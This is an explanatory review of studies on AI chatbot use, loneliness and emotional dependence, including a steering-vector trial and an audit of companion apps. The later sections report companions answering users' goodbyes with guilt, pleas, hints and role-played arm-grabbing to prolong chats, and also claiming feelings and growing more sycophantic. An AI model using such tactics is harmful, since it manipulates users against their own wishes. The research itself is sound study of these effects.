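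People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next, four months later. People whose use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

Folk and Dunn also used a broader measure of how socially connected people felt. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. So both measures suggest that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only the single question about isolation suggests that chatbots make people lonelier.

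Dunn's explanation, in an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, is that social connection is more stable than feelings of isolation. A woman who has felt close to her friends for twenty years may feel isolated for a few months without changing her mind about her friendships. If so, chatbots might affect how isolated people feel from month to month, but affect their sense of social connection only slowly.

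The result for isolation could also be a fluke, since researchers who test several links with two measures are more likely to find a significant one by chance. Or chatbots might affect both measures about equally, with one estimate just reaching statistical significance and the other just missing it. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge readers not to draw strong conclusions from them.

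Even if chatbots do increase isolation, another factor might explain part of the link between using them and feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn checked for several major life events, including moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent. People felt less connected after a break-up but did not use chatbots more, so break-ups are unlikely to explain the link. But they couldn't ask about everything. Slowly worsening depression, for example, could lead someone to start confiding in a chatbot in March and to stop answering her friends' messages in June.

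This is why Folk cautions against calling the result a "spiral", although he thinks it suggests a negative feedback loop. The size of the effects is another reason for caution. If each effect were 0.1 standard deviations, for example, someone who became one standard deviation more isolated in January would be only 0.01 standard deviations more isolated in September as a result. A real spiral would require much stronger effects, at least for some people.

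### Character.AI users a year later

Most of Folk and Dunn's participants didn't use chatbots socially at all. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues followed people who already used Character.AI, so their study is more informative about committed users. Of the 1,182 users who completed the first survey, 439 completed another about 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the chatbots.

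The researchers measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how willing they were to confide in them. People who scored high at the start tended to score high a year later, especially on companionship use (β = 0.49) and intensity (β = 0.43). People who scored high a year later also had lower well-being than others who had reported the same well-being at the start.

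But use at the start had no clear direct association with well-being a year later. For intensity of use, the direct association was −0.03, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence of harm comes mainly from the second survey, which measured use and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have been using chatbots more.

Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by simulating what people's use might have been between the two surveys. The association between use and well-being stayed negative, but it was weaker when the simulated use was closer to what people had reported at the start. We would expect this if unhappiness were partly driving use at the time of the second survey, though recent use might also matter more than use a year earlier.

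### How much displacement could explain

To test whether chatbots affect well-being by displacing human contact, Zhang and colleagues asked people how much time they had spent with others in person over the past week. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. For each standard deviation of extra time with others, well-being was 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives the indirect association:

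−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

If one user uses a companion one standard deviation more intensively than another, we should expect her well-being to be about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact. Judging by the spread of the answers, this is about 0.03 points on the 1-to-7 well-being scale. If two people's expected well-being differs by this much, the one with the higher expected score will be happier about 50.7% of the time. Even with a difference of four standard deviations in intensity, which is about the gap between the lightest and heaviest users in most samples, the heavier user would be only about a tenth of a standard deviation worse off.

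This association is statistically significant, but that only means it is unlikely to be exactly zero. The abstract also states that the links between chatbot use and well-being were "mainly explained" by lower in-person interaction, but the estimates don't support this. After accounting for time with others, intensity still had a direct association of −0.06 with well-being, which was not statistically significant but was more than twice as large as the indirect one. If these estimates are taken at face value, in-person contact accounts for between a quarter and a third of the total association. The results for companionship and confiding are similar.

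Calling this displacement is also a problem, because the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey and so couldn't tell whether people saw others less than they used to. A man who has spent most evenings alone since he was twenty would count as evidence of displacement if he also used Character.AI a lot.

People also answered the questions about contact and well-being in the same survey, so a week in bed with flu would reduce both. The two measures overlap too, because three of the six statements in the well-being score are about loneliness, belonging and support from others. People who see their friends more are likely to agree that they have support, even if they are no happier in other ways. The study is only partly about loneliness, because just one of the six statements is about it.

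### Who came back

Almost 63% of the people in the first survey did not complete the second. About 95% of those who didn't had left Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit and pay participants, so the researchers could not contact them.

This dropout matters more because the people who left differed from those who stayed. People with higher well-being and more intensive chatbot use at the start were less likely to complete the second survey, so the study lost many users for whom chatbots may have been working well. People who came back were also more likely to be single (52%, compared with 41% of the original sample).

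Dropout makes simple comparisons between the two surveys misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second figure comes only from people who returned, and they tended to have lower well-being from the beginning. Some of them may have become less satisfied, but we can't tell how much from these two averages.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted for dropout by estimating how likely each person was to return. Besides well-being and chatbot use, they took into account how many tasks people had completed on Prolific, which predicted returning and probably has little to do with the effects of chatbots. This is better than not adjusting, but it depends on assumptions they couldn't fully check. The results could still make chatbots look worse than they are if people who were thriving with their companions left Prolific for reasons the first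 survey didn't capture, or better if the people who left were in crisis.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of people choosing their own level of use by randomly assigning people to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. It could also detect messages sent to ChatGPT from another device, but it could have missed someone using a different assistant on their phone.

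Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). With an effect of this size, a random member of the two-week group would be less lonely than a random member of the one-day group about 53% of the time. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more. Surveying people repeatedly made it more sensitive, but other teams should repeat the trial before anyone relies on this result.

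People in the two-week group also interacted with more people each day, and the difference grew over the two weeks. They felt more supported by others, and they didn't work any less despite the extra contact. Their general mood and wider well-being did not change detectably.

The two groups still differed in loneliness two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again. Among the 442 people who answered another survey then, the two-week group was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. This doesn't show that the effect had grown, because fewer people answered, the researchers used a different analysis, and the margins of error overlap.

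### Displacement without companionship

These results are surprising because few participants used ChatGPT for company. Most used it mainly for productivity, a fifth said they had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Someone can use ChatGPT to plan meals without seeing a mind in it, and probably isn't attached to it either.

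When people described how their social lives had changed, some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would normally have got from AI. The researchers give the example of asking a family member for a recipe. This takes longer than asking ChatGPT, but the relative may also share news and ask when you are visiting. If AI replaces many small exchanges like this, people could become slightly lonelier even if they never look for an AI companion.

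AI could displace human contact because it is useful, even if the user isn't lonely, doesn't anthropomorphise it and doesn't feel understood by it. This would skip most of the suspected steps from loneliness to dependence, so making chatbots less agreeable or less humanlike might not help much.

However, only 7.7% of answers explicitly mentioned asking other people for help instead of AI. More (18.8%) described seeking more interaction in general, and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions because of less time on devices. People might get the same benefit from giving up YouTube for two weeks. Although 41.5% of answers described better social interactions, 42.3% described little or no change.

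Zhao and colleagues also looked at whether people who saw others more in the first week were less lonely at the end. Time spent socialising accounted for a reduction in loneliness of about 0.03 standard deviations, and satisfaction with social interactions for about 0.05. The researchers analysed these separately, and the two probably overlap. The results fit displacement, but the analysis was exploratory. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to socialise more, so people who felt less lonely for another reason may have become more sociable.

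People who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping, although they should have if displacement depended on time. Those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Perhaps the benefit depends on whether someone has got used to asking AI first, a habit that could take years to develop and might not require much time each day. But people who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

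AI can also help people talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who used AI to prepare for the conversation were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something irrelevant. Two weeks without AI would remove this kind of help too, so the deactivation trial measures AI's net effect on people's social lives.

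### Expectations and the one-day control

People in the trial knew how long they had to go without AI. Someone who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks may expect to feel closer to other people, and this expectation could affect how she answers questions about loneliness, or even lead her to call a friend. An ordinary control group that kept using AI would not have had this expectation.

To reduce this problem, Zhao and colleagues had the control group give up AI for one day. Both groups had signed up to give up AI and did so, which makes their expectations more similar but not the same. One day is unlikely to have a large effect, but if it did reduce loneliness, the trial would slightly underestimate the benefit of stopping for two weeks.

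If participants had simply wanted to please the researchers, they should also have reported a better mood. They didn't, which is some evidence against expectation effects. But they may have specifically expected a better social life, which is where the trial found changes.

The follow-up gives another reason to be careful. People in the two-week group reported using AI less than people in the one-day group did, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups. The two-week group may still have cut down, because the records vary a lot and cover only ChatGPT. But they may also have overstated how much they had changed, and if so, they may have overstated the drop in their loneliness too.

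The groups also received different payments, $80 for going without AI for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. This probably explains why 86% of the two-week group completed the main trial's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group had busier social lives, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts, but this weighting can correct only for characteristics they had measured.

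About a fifth of the people in the two-week group who finished had used AI at some point when they weren't supposed to. The main analysis still included them, which would tend to make the effect of stopping look smaller. The trial also left out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and these may be the people who rely on it most.

### Why the results differ

Most of these studies found small average effects. In every controlled trial except Lu and Guo's, people who used a chatbot for several weeks ended up no less lonely than people who did a comparable activity. No trial showed that assigning people a chatbot made them lonelier than people without one. The evidence that AI increases loneliness comes from people who chose to use it, or who used it already and then stopped.

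| Study | Comparison | Measure | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | UCLA scale | 3 weeks | No detectable difference |
| Li | Chatbot or journal | UCLA scale | 2 weeks | No detectable difference |
| Folk and Dunn | More or less social use | One question on isolation | 4 months between surveys | Slightly more isolated with more use |
| Folk and Dunn | More or less social use | Broader social connection | 4 months between surveys | No clear difference |
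| Zhang and colleagues | More or less engaged users | Six statements on well-being | 12 months | Slightly lower well-being with more use |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | UCLA scale | 2 weeks | Slightly less lonely without AI |

The longer studies found worse results, but they are also the ones in which people chose their own chatbot use, so we can't tell whether the extra months or this choice explains the difference. If time is the reason, chatbots might bring relief for an hour, make no difference after a few weeks and do harm after several months, as people gradually lose touch with their friends. But the deactivation trial found a difference within two weeks, although its participants had already been using ChatGPT for at least a month, and often much longer.

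Differences in measurement explain some of the disagreement. Asking people how they feel after a conversation captures relief that a questionnaire two weeks later will miss. Dunn's suggestion that broad measures change more slowly is less convincing as a general explanation. The UCLA scale is fairly broad, and scores on it changed within two weeks both for Li's students who texted a person and for people who gave up AI. Both groups had more contact with others. Perhaps scores on broad measures change when people's social lives do, and most people's use of chatbots doesn't change them enough.

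It may matter more whether researchers add AI to people's lives or take it away. Ten minutes a day with Replika changes little of a person's routine, but someone who has asked ChatGPT for help with everything for two years and then loses access may have to ask her colleagues and her sister instead. This would explain why adding a chatbot has had so little effect on loneliness while removing one seems to have had some. Trials that introduce people to chatbots could therefore fail to detect a harm that appears only after people have built habits around them.

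These averages are weak evidence about people who are severely lonely. Most of Li's students weren't, Zhao and colleagues studied people who used ChatGPT mainly for work, and Dunn says that researchers still don't know whether chatbots help or harm the loneliest people. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the deactivation trial with people who talk to a companion every day. But these people might feel lonelier in the first two weeks because they missed the companion itself, so the trial would have to continue long enough to see whether they then turned to other people or were left with nobody to talk to.

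## Whether repeated use turns into dependence

Someone can become dependent on a chatbot without becoming lonelier. A trial that measures only loneliness would miss that dependence, so Kirk and colleagues asked people after every conversation how much they had enjoyed the AI, and every week how sad they were that the week's conversations were over.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure something gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or carry on with it. The two usually go together. If a café's coffee gets worse, its customers enjoy it less and stop going. But a long-term smoker may crave cigarettes more than ever while enjoying them less than she used to.

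Researchers treat wanting something more while liking it less as a sign of dependence. People normally stop doing something when they enjoy it less, so if they want it more, something other than pleasure must be bringing them back. In severe cases, such as drug addiction or compulsive gambling, people carry on even when it ruins their health or finances. In milder and more common cases, the activity takes time from sleep, exercise or friends.

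The combination of fading excitement and growing attachment can also be harmless. Kirk and colleagues point out that it happens in good marriages. But a good marriage brings other benefits, such as feeling understood, so they also tested whether people got similar benefits from the AI.

### How a steering vector works

To test whether relationship-seeking behaviour causes this pattern, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to increase and decrease that behaviour in small steps.

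A language model represents the text it is processing as lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which points in a direction that corresponds to a trait in the model's replies. Adding it to the activations gives the replies more of that trait, and subtracting it gives them less.

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted the vector so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The model itself, Llama-3.1-70B, stayed the same. During a conversation, they multiplied the vector by a dose, λ, and added the result to the activations:

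new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Suppose two of the activations are 2.0 and −1.0, and the matching numbers in the vector are 0.4 and 0.2. A dose of 0.5 changes the activations to 2.2 and −0.9. A dose of −1 changes them to 1.6 and −1.2. The real lists are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same.

The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 1 it was very sociable. Written instructions could have had a similar effect, but participants might have persuaded the model to ignore them. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and almost as coherent. However, higher doses also made it more sycophantic, so some of the trial's results could be due to the model agreeing more with participants.

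### The trial

In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses and to either emotional topics, such as health and relationships, or debates about UK policy. They also randomly decided whether the AI would remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the trial.

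Another 1,506 people from the same pool of volunteers had a single session with the AI and answered a further survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign volunteers between the studies.

The table compares people in the four-week trial who talked to relationship-seeking versions (doses of 0.5 and 1) with those who talked to relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1).

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
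|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for helpfulness. People liked the relationship-seeking AI more, but didn't find it more useful.

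### Less enjoyment, more sadness at parting

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The relationship-seeking AI's rating fell by about 0.17 points per session, or 3 points over the month. The relationship-avoiding AI's rating rose by slightly more than that, which accounts for more than half of the change in the gap.

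Meanwhile, people's sadness about the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster at higher doses. They also felt less understood as the weeks went on, especially by the relationship-seeking AI. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a good marriage, in which people should feel better understood as they grow closer.

Relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood slightly more than relationship-avoiding AI did, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, relationship-seeking AI had made no detectable difference to emotional health (−0.02 standard deviations, 95% CI −0.10 to 0.06) or to social health, a score that included loneliness (0.05, 95% CI −0.04 to 0.13). These narrow intervals rule out all but small average effects, so this is better evidence of no benefit than a small trial could provide.

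### The most appealing dose

At a dose of 0.5, people found the AI most engaging, became most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future. All three were lower at a dose of 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. Someone may welcome a chatbot that asks about her day but be put off if it describes its own childhood.

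The study tested only five doses, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their AI at a dose of 0.28, so making such a model more sociable could move it towards the peak.

### Emotional topics and memory

The topic affected reliance more than the dose did. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the AI 9 points more than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. They were also 7 points more likely to want AI companionship in future, although they found the AI less helpful.

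Shi and colleagues report a similar shift in the 28-day ChatGPT trial. Among people who could choose their own topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with an AI rose by 9.5% and the preference for discussing them with a human fell by 5.4%. Nobody had instructed ChatGPT to act as a companion, so talking to it about personal matters may be enough to make people want to do it again.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (−0.09 standard deviations). But the emotional conversations may not have harmed them. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had a single session, while the policy group's was 0.16 standard deviations better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more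 beneficial. However, arguing with an AI about UK policy seems unlikely to improve emotional health. The people who signed up for a month of daily conversations may instead have differed from those who signed up for a single session.

Giving the AI a memory made people see it as slightly more of a friend (by 3 points), but not as more engaging or likeable. People did notice the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those whose AI had a memory gave an average rating of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. Even without a memory, relationship-seeking versions seemed about 13 points more personalised than relationship-avoiding ones, so people can apparently mistake a friendly manner for memory.

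### Seeing a friend, and a mind

The largest effect was on how people saw the AI. On a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", people who used relationship-seeking versions rated it 14 points closer to "friend", although the average participant still saw it as more like a tool.

The relationship-seeking versions made AI in general seem 11 points more conscious and raised people's ratings of whether it really is conscious by 5 points. The increase in belief matters more for anthropomorphism, because someone can find a chatbot lifelike while being sure that it isn't conscious. Most participants still didn't believe that AI is conscious, but a month with one chatbot had changed their view of AI in general. Emotional topics and memory also made AI seem more conscious, by about 5 points each.

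The suspected chain could start with the chatbot's behavior as well as with loneliness, since that behavior led people to see more of a mind in it. If a survey finds more anthropomorphism among heavy users, the way their chatbots behave may be the cause.

### One more person in 23

Averages can't show whether the same people liked the AI less and wanted it more. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated how each participant's liking (how engaging and likeable the AI was) and wanting (sadness that the week's conversations were over) had changed, and sorted people into four groups:

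| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell or did not develop |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | About 45% | About 13% |
| Liking fell | About 23% | About 19% |

One study treats the 23% of participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less as showing signs of dependence. It estimates that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who talk to relationship-seeking AI instead of relationship-avoiding AI.

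This figure comes from an odds ratio of 1.28. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Kirk and colleagues give the share of all participants who showed the pattern (23.0%) but not the share in the relationship-avoiding group, which the calculation needs. A share of about 21% fits their result:

1. The odds in the relationship-avoiding group are 0.21 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.27.
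2. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.34 in the relationship-seeking group.
3. Odds of 0.34 correspond to a share of 0.34 ÷ 1.34 ≈ 25.4%.
4. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or about one person in 23.

The average of 21% and 25.4% is also close to the overall 23.0%, so the inferred baseline is plausible.

The estimate is imprecise. With about 800 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 8.5 percentage points, or from one person in several hundred to one in 12. Another version of the paper gives one in 20, based on an odds ratio of 1.32. It also gives one in 12 for people who discussed emotional topics with relationship-seeking AI, compared with people who debated policy with relationship-avoiding AI. Discussing emotional topics with relationship-seeking AI is the combination closest to how people use companions.

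It is also unclear how many of the 23% were becoming dependent. The groups seem to be based only on whether liking and wanting rose or fell, so a woman whose liking dropped from 71 to 70 while her sadness rose from 40 to 41 would count. Wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 42%. If the two changes were unrelated, 68% of that 42%, or about 29% of participants, would show the pattern. The actual share was only 23% because liking and wanting tended to move together.

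Kirk and colleagues also compared how far wanting outpaced liking in each person. The gap was larger, by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations, among people who used relationship-seeking AI or discussed emotional topics. This measure avoids the problem of counting tiny changes, but someone could like the AI more every week and still have a large gap if their wanting rose even faster.

### Is this dependence?

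Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. People are often sad when a holiday or an evening class ends, and 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study. Distress at separation is also a standard marker of attachment, according to Harvard University, so missing an AI does not by itself suggest addiction.

Kirk and colleagues also let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. After a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% after a single session. Those who said goodbye had been much sadder about the conversations ending than those who didn't (66 against 36 out of 100). But people were not clearly more likely, on average, to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions than to relationship-avoiding ones, and some may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity about how the AI would respond.

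The stronger wish for AI companionship is better evidence, because it concerns what people expected to do after the trial. However, people still found the relationship-seeking AI 4 points more engaging at the end, so perhaps they wanted more AI companionship because they had liked it more, as is usually the case with liking and wanting.

The relationship-avoiding AI was also colder than the unaltered model. Some of the differences may arise because talking to a formal machine every day is dull, and making an ordinary chatbot more sociable could have a smaller effect.

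Kirk and colleagues argue that repetition was necessary, because a single session with relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on the wish for companionship or on belief in AI consciousness. But they did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of conversations, so the keenest participants may have chosen the longer study. People in the longer study also answered these questions just after their last conversation, while the others answered about a month after their only one. The effects of daily conversations might also have faded after a month without the AI.

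On average, people's attachment to the relationship-seeking AI grew while their enjoyment of it fell, and their health did not improve. This fits a mild form of dependence, in which a habit persists without doing much good. The trial doesn't show that anyone lost control of their use or neglected the rest of their life for the AI. Participants also had to talk to it every weekday, so we can't tell who would have kept using it by choice.

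The results also don't show that lonely people were more affected than others. After correcting for the number of tests, none of 104 comparisons showed that relationship-seeking behaviour or emotional topics affected one group more than another. One version of the paper does report that lonelier users, heavy AI users and some other groups were more susceptible to the AI's influence. Lonelier people may have given higher ratings whichever AI they talked to.

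### How attachment forms

Most of Kirk and colleagues' participants were not companion users. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 Americans who already used Replika or Character.AI. They propose that people first form an idea of what the chatbot is, then feel as if they have a relationship with it, then engage with it more, and finally become attached or dependent.

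In a comparison of several ways of seeing a chatbot, only seeing it as having agency, meaning the ability to think, plan and act, consistently predicted feeling a relationship with it. Seeing it as able to feel pain or joy did not. If this is right, people could become attached to a capable and responsive chatbot that doesn't pretend to have emotions.

But the evidence for the sequence is weak. Hwang and colleagues tested 840 paths through their measures, and all were significant except those involving how positive people's disclosures were. When they swapped the two middle steps, about half the paths were still significant. This suggests that people who like their companion give high ratings on nearly every scale, which makes it hard to tell what came first.

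In a second study, 110 of these users talked once a week for four weeks to a new chatbot that had been given only basic instructions to listen and respond. The table shows how many points higher they rated their own companion than the new chatbot on 7-point scales.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Thinking about it a lot | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
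| Urge to use it more | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Distress at losing it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship can develop within a month, because from the third week most ratings of the new chatbot moved towards the ratings people gave their own companions. But attachment ratings were already close after one conversation, much too soon for a relationship to have formed. The researchers think people carried over expectations from their own companions. They also acknowledge that less engaged participants were more likely to leave. Only 84 participants remained in the fourth week, so these departures could explain some of the apparent growth.

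By the fourth week, people's attachment to the new chatbot had nearly caught up, but the gap in distress at losing the chatbot was as large as in the first week. Perhaps such distress takes longer than a month to develop, or requires more than one conversation a week.

### A year later

A longer study also suggests that attachment can grow without dependence. In 2024, Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least 10 minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. After five weeks, the first group was more attached to the AI, but neither group reported more dependence.

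*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of these people again a year later. Participants who had been more motivated to use AI at the end of the original trial reported more problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with life. This was true whether they wanted to escape from problems, have company, be entertained or get things done. How much they used AI to manage their feelings explained more of the link than how often they used it.

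This supports the idea that why people use AI matters more than how much they use it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, also casts doubt on measures based on time. It reports that participants' accounts of their own behaviour did not fit some current ideas of AI dependence.

However, Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in the last survey, so some people may have had the problem before the year began. The original version of their questionnaire covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is a way of managing feelings, so the two measures probably overlap. They left out the statements about feeling anxious without access and failing to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar ground. These are among the clearest signs of dependence, so a high score could come mostly from absorption and emotional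 use.

Loneliness before the original trial did not reliably predict problematic use a year later. Of the personal characteristics Suh and colleagues tested, including impulsivity and mental health, only age reliably predicted it. With 114 people, the margin of error for a correlation is about 0.18 either way, so loneliness could still have a modest effect.

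## Design choices that raise or lower dependence

Companies decide how a chatbot responds when someone says goodbye, confides in it or has been talking for three hours. Researchers have tested a few of these choices. Most measured how long people kept chatting or how they felt about the chatbot, and very few measured dependence.

### Saying goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, which gives the company a last chance to persuade them to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three collections of conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". These phrases appeared in about 12% of conversations with two AI companions and in 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share passed 50% among people who sent the most messages.

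Researchers audited six popular companion apps to measure how often they respond to a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
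| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Another 16% hinted at something the user would miss, and 13% involved restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm.

The audit doesn't show that the companies planned these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and their creators may have made some of them clingy on purpose. Most conversations also contain no goodbye. If people say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations and get a manipulative reply 37% of the time, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations include such a reply. Heavy users probably see them more often.

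To test whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person to receive a friendly reply or one of five manipulative ones. People could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
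|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| A hint that she has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The hint led to about 16 times as many messages as the friendly goodbye, but the goodbye led to hardly any, and the extra time was only 82 seconds.

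The hint made people curious, while the other replies tended to annoy them into sending a few more messages. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the user had repeated that they wanted to leave. One person replied to Jessie's plea, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but many were polite, even to a chatbot that had just role-played grabbing them.

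Guilt explained none of the extra chatting, perhaps because people had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* predicts that pleas like hers will work better on people who are already attached. In a real conversation described in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a woman told her AI partner she felt guilty for not making enough time for him. The experiment may understate how well guilt works on attached users. The hint doesn't seem to need any attachment, since in a second experiment with 1,160 people it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

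In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a user's goodbye and the app's reply, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the arm-grabbing, 70 after the plea and 43 after the hint. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop the arm-grabbing and the plea but keep the hint, which is the most effective tactic.

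These results come from a single session with paid participants, and staying an extra minute and a half is not dependence. The tactic could matter more if someone lost half an hour of sleep to it every night, but the experiments were too short to test that.

### Claims of feelings and needs

Some companions say that they need the user at other times too. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that called the relationship irreplaceable and made their love depend on how much the user put into it. One user felt that a companion's whole sense of time came from their conversations, but suspected that this was "partly the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". When another user's parents didn't want her to go to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much the concert meant to her.

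Milder versions appear when people use generative AI for emotional support. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), the AI repeatedly assured 12 participants that it would always be there for them. Eight had chats in which it claimed to have a presence or feelings, with lines such as "I feel this in my bones".

Interviews and transcripts like these can show that chatbots claim to have feelings, but not how those claims affect people. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues provides better evidence of effects, and it found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased people's attachment. But that behaviour includes humour as well as simulated emotion, and it came with more sycophancy, so we don't know how much of the increase came from claims of feelings. If they caused most of it, a company could reduce attachment by removing them and still keep a friendly tone.

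### Voice, memory and messages from the chatbot

Voice and memory give less reason to worry. In Fang and colleagues' trial, an expressive voice made people talk for longer but didn't detectably change their loneliness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory made the AI seem only slightly more like a friend. Memory might matter more after a year, when a companion has stored things about someone that nobody else knows.

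Companions can also send the first message. This may influence dependence more than either of the design choices above, because the user no longer has to decide to start a conversation. The evidence so far comes from users of some companions, who describe constant pushes to engage more. Any app maker could easily test the effect by turning these messages off for a random half of its users and comparing how many in each group still open the app.

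### Revenue that grows with time spent

De Freitas and colleagues suspect that manipulative goodbyes come from the way companies make money. Users who chat longer see more advertisements and give companies more chances to sell them something. Flourish, the app with no manipulative replies, belongs to a wellness-focused public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium add-ons.

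The other five apps fit this explanation less well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, but Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies of the five. Replika had no advertisements, yet its rate was more than twice Chai's. The audit covered only six apps, which differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence about the role of revenue.

Shi and colleagues want regulators to require companies to separate emotional support from engagement metrics. For example, a company comparing two versions of its model could exclude conversations about break-ups when measuring how long people stay. Users could still get attached, but this would prevent the company from choosing a model because it keeps upset people talking.

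### A less personal or less agreeable manner

Judging by the same trial, making a chatbot more formal reduces attachment, but it may also make the chatbot less comforting. In the earlier loneliness experiments by De Freitas's team, a caring companion relieved loneliness much more than an unemotional assistant did.

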